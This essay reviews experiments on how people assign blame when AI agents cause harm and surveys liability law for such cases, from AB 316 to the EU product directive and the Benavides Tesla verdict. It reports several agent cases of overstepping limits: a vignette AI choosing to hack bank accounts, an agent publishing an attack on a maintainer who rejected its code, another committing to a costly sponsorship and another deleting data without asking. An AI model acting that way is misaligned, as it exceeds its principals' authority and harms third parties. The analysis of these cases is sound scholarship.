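Jurors, colleagues and newspaper readers usually judge blame by intuition when they learn that an AI agent has done harm. Psychologists study these judgements with vignettes, which are short stories written in several versions. Participants read a version and rate how much blame each party deserves. Differences in the ratings between versions show which details affect people's judgements.

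### Crashes with two drivers

Much of the early work was about cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. One steers, and the other watches and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine.

In some versions only the watching driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. Participants blamed whoever swerved. In the first study, a machine that swerved got an average rating of about 82, compared with 19 for a machine that drove correctly. The ratings for humans were almost the same.

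In other versions, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the watching driver failed to step in. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever was steering, even though they rated the two as equally competent. A machine that steered badly received a blame rating of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 for the same mistake when its backup was another machine. This leniency disappeared in a further study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

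Awad and colleagues saw a similar pattern after the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, when neither the driver nor the autopilot braked. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence for it. In the experiments, blame ratings for the machine also covered the company that made the car, so leniency towards the machine could benefit the company.

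People sometimes blame a person who could not have prevented the harm. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier work in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. These occupants closely resemble Elish's "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for the failures of automated systems over which they had little control.

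People can hold an AI system partly responsible even when it only gives warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the story ended in a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible if it was switched on than if it was off, and the driver 28 points less. Yet most of them described the assistant as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system didn't use AI, and switching it on didn't significantly change the responsibility ratings.

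Participants also gave the AI assistant much more credit than blame, holding it 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed. In a university press release, reprinted as Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Bahrami suggested that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit something that isn't human. A simpler explanation may be that a warning has worked if it prevents a crash, but if the car crashes anyway, it is reasonable to ask why the driver didn't act on the warning.

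### A lending team makes a mistake

In newer studies, the AI is a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a team that approves loans at a bank, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. An audit later finds that "the team" was responsible for something bad, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants never learn which member made the mistake.

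Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the human employee and the teammate, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. In some versions participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The table gives the human's share out of 100.

| What went wrong, and whom participants judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
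| **Discrimination, oneself (first study)** | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| **Falsified client records, someone else** | 64.6 or 65.6 (the article gives both) | 51.4 |
| **Wrong file numbers, someone else** | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| **Loans that clients couldn't repay, oneself** | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| **Discrimination, someone else** | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| **Discrimination, oneself (fourth study)** | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every version, participants assigned the human about 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves and an AI would seem easy to blame.

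Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI because they see the human as more autonomous. In the second experiment, they asked which team member had more freedom to plan the work and to decide without consulting anyone. Participants thought the human had more freedom than an AI teammate, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the human's responsibility. But the researchers did not vary the AI's autonomy, and they asked about autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, so some participants may have described the human as free because they had already blamed the human. The researchers also tested whether the effect arose because people saw less of a mind in the AI or because the AI threatened their self-worth, and neither explanation accounted for it.

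Part of the difference may also come from the questions. In every study except the first, participants used sliders to answer both who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. The punishment question favours giving more to the human, because it is hard to picture punishing an AI system. The first study, without that question, found the smallest effect, 7 points. The fourth study found an effect of 10 points when it told people much the same story about themselves. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the effect did appear without the punishment question.

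Accepting blame is also easy when the loan is imaginary. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, by contrast, students answered real questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who could use it freely tended to claim credit for their correct answers and hold the AI responsible for their errors.

### Who chose to rob the bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants much more about who did what. In their main story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

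Other versions changed who set the goal and who chose the means. In one, Henry tells the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In another, he only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its influence and starts hacking. In a further experiment, the AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less.

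| What happened | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Henry told the AI to hack the bank** | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| **Henry asked for money, and the AI chose to hack** | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| **The AI chose both the goal and the hacking** | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| **The AI told Henry to hack the bank** | 57.3 for the AI's instruction, 87.1 for Henry's hacking | See left |
| **The AI asked for money, and Henry chose to hack** | 93.9 | 25.9 |

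When the instruction included the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he had given the order or carried it out. For example, when the AI told the human, Henry, to hack the bank, they rated his blame at 87.1 and the AI's at 57.3. When the instruction was innocent, they blamed whoever had decided to hack.

Participants still blamed Henry more than the AI in each comparable role. They gave him 93.9 and the AI 73.7 for choosing to hack, and 49.7 and 25.9 for merely asking for money. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. But participants blamed the AI no differently when it chose the goal as well as the means, so blame doesn't seem to rise steadily with autonomy.

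Another experiment added the developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to run adequate safety tests, and Henry had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Henry's at 36.4. Henry's blame was lower than the 49.7 he received without the developer in the story, even though the new version added that he had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame hardly changed. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway. Here participants rated Henry's blame at 87.5, the developer's at 77.8 and the AI's at 49.2.

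The blame assigned to Henry fell further, to 28.2, when the story kept everyone's actions the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The lending studies seem to show that people blame the human, while the hacking studies seem to show that they blame the AI. Differences in what participants knew explain most of this conflict. The bank's audit attributed the mistake only to "the team", so participants had to guess who had made it, and they relied on their general beliefs about people and AI systems. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI had chosen to commit a crime that Henry never mentioned.

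The two sets of studies also compare different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who worked with an AI to people who worked with another human, which can't show whether people blame the human more than the AI. In their first study, participants kept 47.8 points for themselves and gave the AI slightly more than half, but they still took more responsibility than people with a human colleague did. Carro and Lagnado mostly compared Henry with the AI in the same story. When they put a human and an AI in the same role, the human got more blame, which fits the lending studies well.

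Other evidence suggests that people do adjust their judgements when they know how much the AI did. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* compares judgements of responsibility for a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As the AI's involvement increased, the human's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

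Ambiguity can't fully explain these results, since Awad and colleagues' participants knew that both drivers had made a mistake and still blamed the human more. A good test would be to repeat the lending story but add that the AI had changed the applicants' scores without asking anyone. If the ambiguity explanation is right, participants should give most of the responsibility to the AI.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

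A court can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who blame one have to reassign that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how they do this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault only if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

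Of the participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often where the company had contributed to the harm. One juror gave an AI system 65% of the fault because it had deleted a shop's data "without checking with anyone first". Another thought the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who saw more of a mind in everyday AI systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI, consistent with Nyilasy and colleagues' findings on mind perception.

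The jurors then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again. In one case, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The AI company trains the system on the novel, and strangers get the system to reproduce long excerpts. The author loses a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors who had first divided the fault the same way gave three different divisions the second time.

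| | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three jurors at first** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **One juror afterwards** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Another juror afterwards** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **The remaining juror afterwards** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user. The amount depends on the baseline. On the absolute baseline, the company should take over the AI's whole 15%, which gives a split of 10%, 55% and 35%. Only the juror who chose that split avoided a leak. On the proportional baseline, everyone's share should grow by the same factor. The humans and the company had 85% between them, so dividing each share by 0.85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The juror who chose that split didn't leak any blame on this baseline either, but the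 one who ended with 25%, 30% and 45% did.

Of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 73% (71 of 97) on the absolute baseline and 27% (26 of 95) on the proportional one. The higher figure is right only if the company should answer for everything its AI does. The lower one assumes that the AI's fault is no more closely connected to the company than to the author, which is hard to believe of a system the company trained and ran. On either baseline, leaked blame can reduce the money victims receive. If a court reduced the author's compensation by his share of the fault, he would get $90,000 under the split chosen by the juror who gave him 10% and $75,000 under that of the juror who gave him 25%.

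Some of these changes may have little to do with the AI. The juror who ended with 25%, 30% and 45% lowered the company's share even though there was now more fault to distribute, so this juror seems to have reconsidered the whole case.

In the last part of the experiment, some jurors learned about rules under which one percentage point of fault can decide who pays, such as a rule that a victim with half the fault gets nothing. These jurors moved their fault percentages across such a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned of the rule. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. No juror who explained a change mentioned the money.

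Jurors were much more consistent about who was more at fault than about how much more, so the order is more reliable than the exact percentages. For each juror, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties by whether the juror thought they should and could have prevented the harm. With the AI excluded, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault in 84% of the comparisons. But when two parties ranked equally, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

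### From blame ratings to deserved blame

A high rating doesn't show that someone deserves blame. *Owning Decisions* notes that fair accountability usually requires knowledge and control, but participants can blame a person who lacked them. They rated Henry 49.4 in the version where he had only told an AI about his political plans, though it is hard to see what he did wrong. *Owning what one did not make* therefore treats justified responsibility and an audience's allocation of blame as separate questions, and Carro and Lagnado present their work as descriptive.

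Like the Henry who asked for money, MJ Rathbun's operator set an innocent goal, and the AI chose the harmful means. Carro and Lagnado's participants would therefore probably have blamed the agent more than the operator. Their judgment wouldn't weaken the case against the operator for letting the agent publish without review, but it suggests that the public may be too forgiving of operators who don't check what their agents do.

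Experiments are useful for finding judgements that can't all be right. If Henry deserves the same blame however the story describes the AI's components, then blame ratings of 49.7 and 28.2 can't both be correct. It's harder to say that participants were wrong to blame him less when the story included a negligent developer. Zimmerman argued that one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, and participants seem to have disagreed. But after reading about the developer, they also thought Henry was less able to foresee the harm, and people who can't foresee a harm deserve less blame. Participants might have reasoned that an ordinary user can expect a popular product to have passed proper safety tests.

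Nyilasy and colleagues say that participants had no reason to favour either teammate, so they should have split the responsibility equally. That is right about who caused the mistake, but an AI without moral understanding should get no blame for it. Its human teammate may also have had a greater duty to check for discrimination, because nobody else on the team could recognise it. The extra 7 to 14 points given to the human might then be too few. They might also be unfair to an employee who had no time to check. The slider gave participants no way to blame the bank or the developer instead.

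Carro and Lagnado think their results count against responsibility gaps, because people still blamed humans when the AI acted on its own. But the developer in their story had skipped proper safety tests, and even Sparrow would blame a negligent developer. A better test would use a story in which harm occurred even though everyone had taken reasonable care. If participants still wanted to blame someone, that would support one half of Da Silva's definition of a gap, the intuition that someone should be responsible. Deciding whether anyone actually met the conditions for blame would still require moral argument.

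## How courts and statutes divide fault

Unlike the mock jurors who put some of the fault on an AI system, real judges and juries can divide fault and damages only among people and companies. Most of the rules they use are much older than AI. Some tie liability fairly closely to blame, while others mainly determine who pays.

### One loss under several rules

Suppose a homeowner goes abroad for the winter and leaves her house with a caretaker, who lets an AI agent run the heating. To save money, the agent turns the heating off during a frost. A pipe bursts and the flood does $100,000 of damage. A jury finds the caretaker 60% at fault for not checking on the agent, the developer 30% for letting it switch off heating in freezing weather, and the owner 10% for ignoring an alert on her phone.

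| Rule | Effect on the $100,000 loss | Does it follow blame? |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative fault** | The owner loses her own 10% and can recover $90,000 | Roughly |
| **Several liability** | The caretaker owes $60,000 and the developer $30,000 | Roughly |
| **Joint and several liability** | The owner can collect the whole $90,000 from either of them | In who must pay, but not in how much |
| **Vicarious liability** | If the caretaker is an employee, his employer also owes his $60,000 | Not for the employer |
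| **Strict product liability** | The developer owes compensation if a defect in the agent caused the flood, however careful it was | No |

Even comparative fault and several liability match moral blame only roughly. The law compares each party with a reasonable person, so a caretaker who did his best may still be legally at fault. The percentages of fault must also add up to 100, although moral blame has no fixed total.

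The choice between several liability and joint and several liability matters most when a defendant can't pay. If the caretaker is bankrupt, the owner gets $30,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, she gets $90,000 from the developer, which is left with a worthless claim against the caretaker. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common compromise in which only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe the whole amount. This rule wouldn't help the owner here, because only the bankrupt caretaker meets the threshold.

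Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when jurors shift the AI's share of fault to a user with no money. It would not help when jurors shift fault to the victim, because courts deduct the victim's share first.

### Matching the doctrine to the interaction

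These rules divide a loss once a jury has decided who was at fault. That decision is harder when an AI agent has chosen its own steps. Yao proposes identifying which of Bratman's conditions for acting together failed, and using that to determine which existing doctrine fits the case. Yao uses the conditions only as a diagnostic, and doesn't claim that people and AI systems really share intentions.

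| Interaction | Who plans | Matching doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure tool use** | The human controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings |
| **Joint planning, AI chooses the means** | The human sets the goal | The control test for independent contractors |
| **Joint planning, AI advises** | The human carries out the AI's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
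| **Autonomous drift** | The AI pursues a goal nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability |

Under the control test, a client who tells a contractor what to achieve, but not how, is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Under the "frolic and detour" doctrine, an employer remains liable if a delivery driver takes a slightly longer route to buy lunch (a detour), but not if he abandons his round to visit a friend in another city (a frolic).

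Yao applies these categories to the harmful step, not to the whole incident, by asking four questions about the interaction log, the timestamped record of what the user and the agent did:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected third parties, without asking for confirmation?

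If a chain connects the goal to the harm, the agent chose an unauthorised means and the control test applies. Otherwise, the agent drifted. The agent has a duty to ask the user before taking a high-risk step, but such a step doesn't by itself determine the category.

### Davos, invented cases and the coding agent

In the Davos case, the user asked for a speaking slot or some meetings, and his agent agreed to a costly sponsorship. Sponsoring an event is a recognisable way to get into it, so the harm can be traced back to what the user wanted. Whether the agent was allowed to promise money depends on its settings, but it made a major financial commitment without asking. Yao therefore treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to the user's goal. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If the user knowingly gave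 the agent general authority to make contracts, he may share the fault.

A court might never divide fault in this case. The user lost money, but nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in product cases. His dispute with the organisers would depend mainly on contract law and whether the agent could bind him.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The four questions help less here because the AI gave advice and the lawyers themselves took the harmful step of filing the brief. Yao looks instead at what the system showed the lawyers. If it presented the invented cases as retrieved ones, without sources or warnings, the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation.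 If it labelled them as unverified and the lawyers didn't check them, the fault is mainly the lawyers'.

The court sanctioned the lawyers and did not have to decide whether the developer owed anyone anything. The sanctions are also easy to defend morally. Checking citations is part of a lawyer's role, and even if the screen had misled the lawyers, that would be a poor excuse, since they could have looked the cases up elsewhere.

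In the matplotlib case, Yao classes the operator's instructions as joint planning and the writing of the attack as closer to drift. Its publication raises a design question, because the system let the agent publish without confirmation. Classing the writing as closer to drift is debatable, because an agent trying to get its code accepted might try to pressure the maintainer who rejected it by attacking him. If its log contained such a step, the attack would be an unauthorised means rather than drift. The distinction matters because, on Yao's account, drift ends the user's liability entirely. The operator deleted the server, so nobody can check the log. Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them, here the operator.

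### Handing over more and owing less

The contractor analogy is the weakest part of the framework. A client can reasonably avoid liability for a builder's methods partly because the victim can sue the builder. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao assigns the liability to the developer or deployer. This gives users an incentive to supervise less, because a user who approves every message controls the means and may be liable for a bad one, while a user who only sets a goal and leaves the agent to run is not liable under the analogy. Morally, this is backwards. As Porter argues, people who delegate a task stay connected to what the machine does.

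Yao anticipates part of this objection. The log records a user's choice to put an agent into autonomous mode, and an informed choice may increase the user's share of the fault. This correction is sensible, but it requires asking whether the user was careless, which the contractor analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Exceptions in contractor law offer a better solution. Clients generally remain liable for carelessness in choosing or instructing a contractor, and often for especially dangerous work. A homeowner who hires a roofer she knows to be drunk can't escape liability just because she never told him how to lay tiles. Likewise, an operator who gives an untested agent a public blog and tells it not to ask questions has chosen and instructed it carelessly. But if these exceptions cover most risky uses of agents, a court might as well ask directly what care the operator should have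 taken.

The analogy also depends on someone further up the chain being able to pay. If the user is exempt and the agent runs on free software from a volunteer, the victim may get nothing. Yao accepts that the framework doesn't guarantee compensation and suggests insurance, strict liability or no-fault funds for such cases.

### California: autonomy is no defence

In October 2025 California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the *Civil Code*. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, defendants might otherwise argue that the system's behaviour is an independent force that breaks the chain of causation, for example when the system writes something defamatory.

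The law removes only this excuse. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence of other parties' fault, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. So the statute doesn't make anyone liable merely for using AI. It largely fits the moral reply to Matthias and Sparrow, that a machine's choice doesn't excuse the people who released it, although they might be excused if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

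AB 316 is hard to reconcile with Yao's treatment of drift. Since it applies to users as well as developers, a Californian operator probably couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had gone on a frolic. The operator would have to argue that a reasonable person wouldn't have expected the harm, which is much harder for someone who never looked at what the agent was doing.

### Colorado: shares for developers and deployers

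The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide responsibility between the developers and deployers of automated systems according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination claims. The law covers systems that materially influence decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Suppose hiring software rejects applicants because of their age and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the developer is 70% at fault for using biased records and the employer is 30% at fault for ignoring complaints, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. Under this rule, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract, so it would owe nothing if it had sold the software only for scheduling interviews. This limit is close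 to treating foresight as a ground for moral responsibility, although a developer can sometimes foresee a misuse without intending or advertising it.

The act also voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse a properly documented system. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to divide liability by contract. Colorado's rule stops a powerful developer from making a small employer pay for the developer's mistakes, though both can still buy insurance.

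People who receive an adverse decision can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. The electricity company's supervisor, with 72 seconds for each household, would not meet this standard.

### The European Union: software as a product

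The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025).

Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects whether it is defective. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls. Matthias's programmer, who blamed what the Mars rover had learned during operation, would have a much weaker defence under this rule.

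Someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If the flood happened in Europe and the heating agent was defective, its developer could owe the full $90,000 despite having only 30% of the fault. Only the owner's fault could reduce the sum. National law would determine whether the developer could recover anything from the caretaker afterwards.

Even so, the directive leaves manufacturers one defense that resembles a moral excuse. They owe nothing if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This presumption resembles Yao's proposal for missing logs.

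The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not cover the Davos fee or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might exempt the makers of OpenClaw.

### The Benavides verdict

The most prominent American verdict on such a division involves a car with driver assistance, not an AI agent. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, but according to the Expert Institute, he had also pressed the accelerator, which disabled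 the cruise control's braking.

In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It awarded $59 million in compensation to the dead woman's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company, with a third of the fault, owes about $243 million, or 74% of the total award. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

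The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending.

The victims' side argued that the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features weren't customary in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

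The brief also explains that Florida courts identify a defect by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The second question is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless, so "strict" liability for a design can depend on blame more than its name suggests.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award because punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing and the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This fails as a moral argument because McGee's recklessness doesn't make Tesla any less guilty, the same point Zimmerman made with his gunmen. A better defence rests only on Tesla's conduct. If the car met every standard of its day, as the Chamber maintains, it is hard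 to see why Tesla deserved $200 million of punishment. But Electrek emphasises that the jury saw internal Tesla evidence and considered how the company had marketed Autopilot. A company that encourages drivers to trust a system too much bears some blame when they stop paying attention.

### Compensation and deterrence

Courts have good reasons to make some parties pay more than their share of the blame. The developer of the heating agent doesn't deserve to pay for the caretaker's carelessness. But if the caretaker is bankrupt and the developer doesn't cover his share, the owner must bear $60,000 of it, despite being less at fault than either of them. Vicarious liability has a similar justification, since the employer benefits from the work, can usually pay, and can insure against mistakes.

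Deterrence can require a division of liability that departs even further from blame. Suppose the agent floods 20 houses a year, causing $2 million in losses, and the developer could prevent this by spending $1 million a year on testing. The testing is worthwhile for society, but if the developer owes 30% of each loss, it saves only $600,000 by testing and has no financial reason to do it. If it owes 90%, it saves $1.8 million. That incentive disappears if the developer can recover 60% of every loss from the caretakers, because its own share of the losses falls back to $600,000.

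The Chamber warns that heavy liability may lead manufacturers to abandon features that save lives. This worry is reasonable because a manufacturer pays for accidents that courts trace to its system but receives nothing for those the system prevents. But it concerns how much companies should pay, not whether they deserve blame.

The law can also require less than morality does. Shambaugh has a strong moral complaint against MJ Rathbun's operator and perhaps a defamation claim, but he can't collect anything from a person he can't identify.
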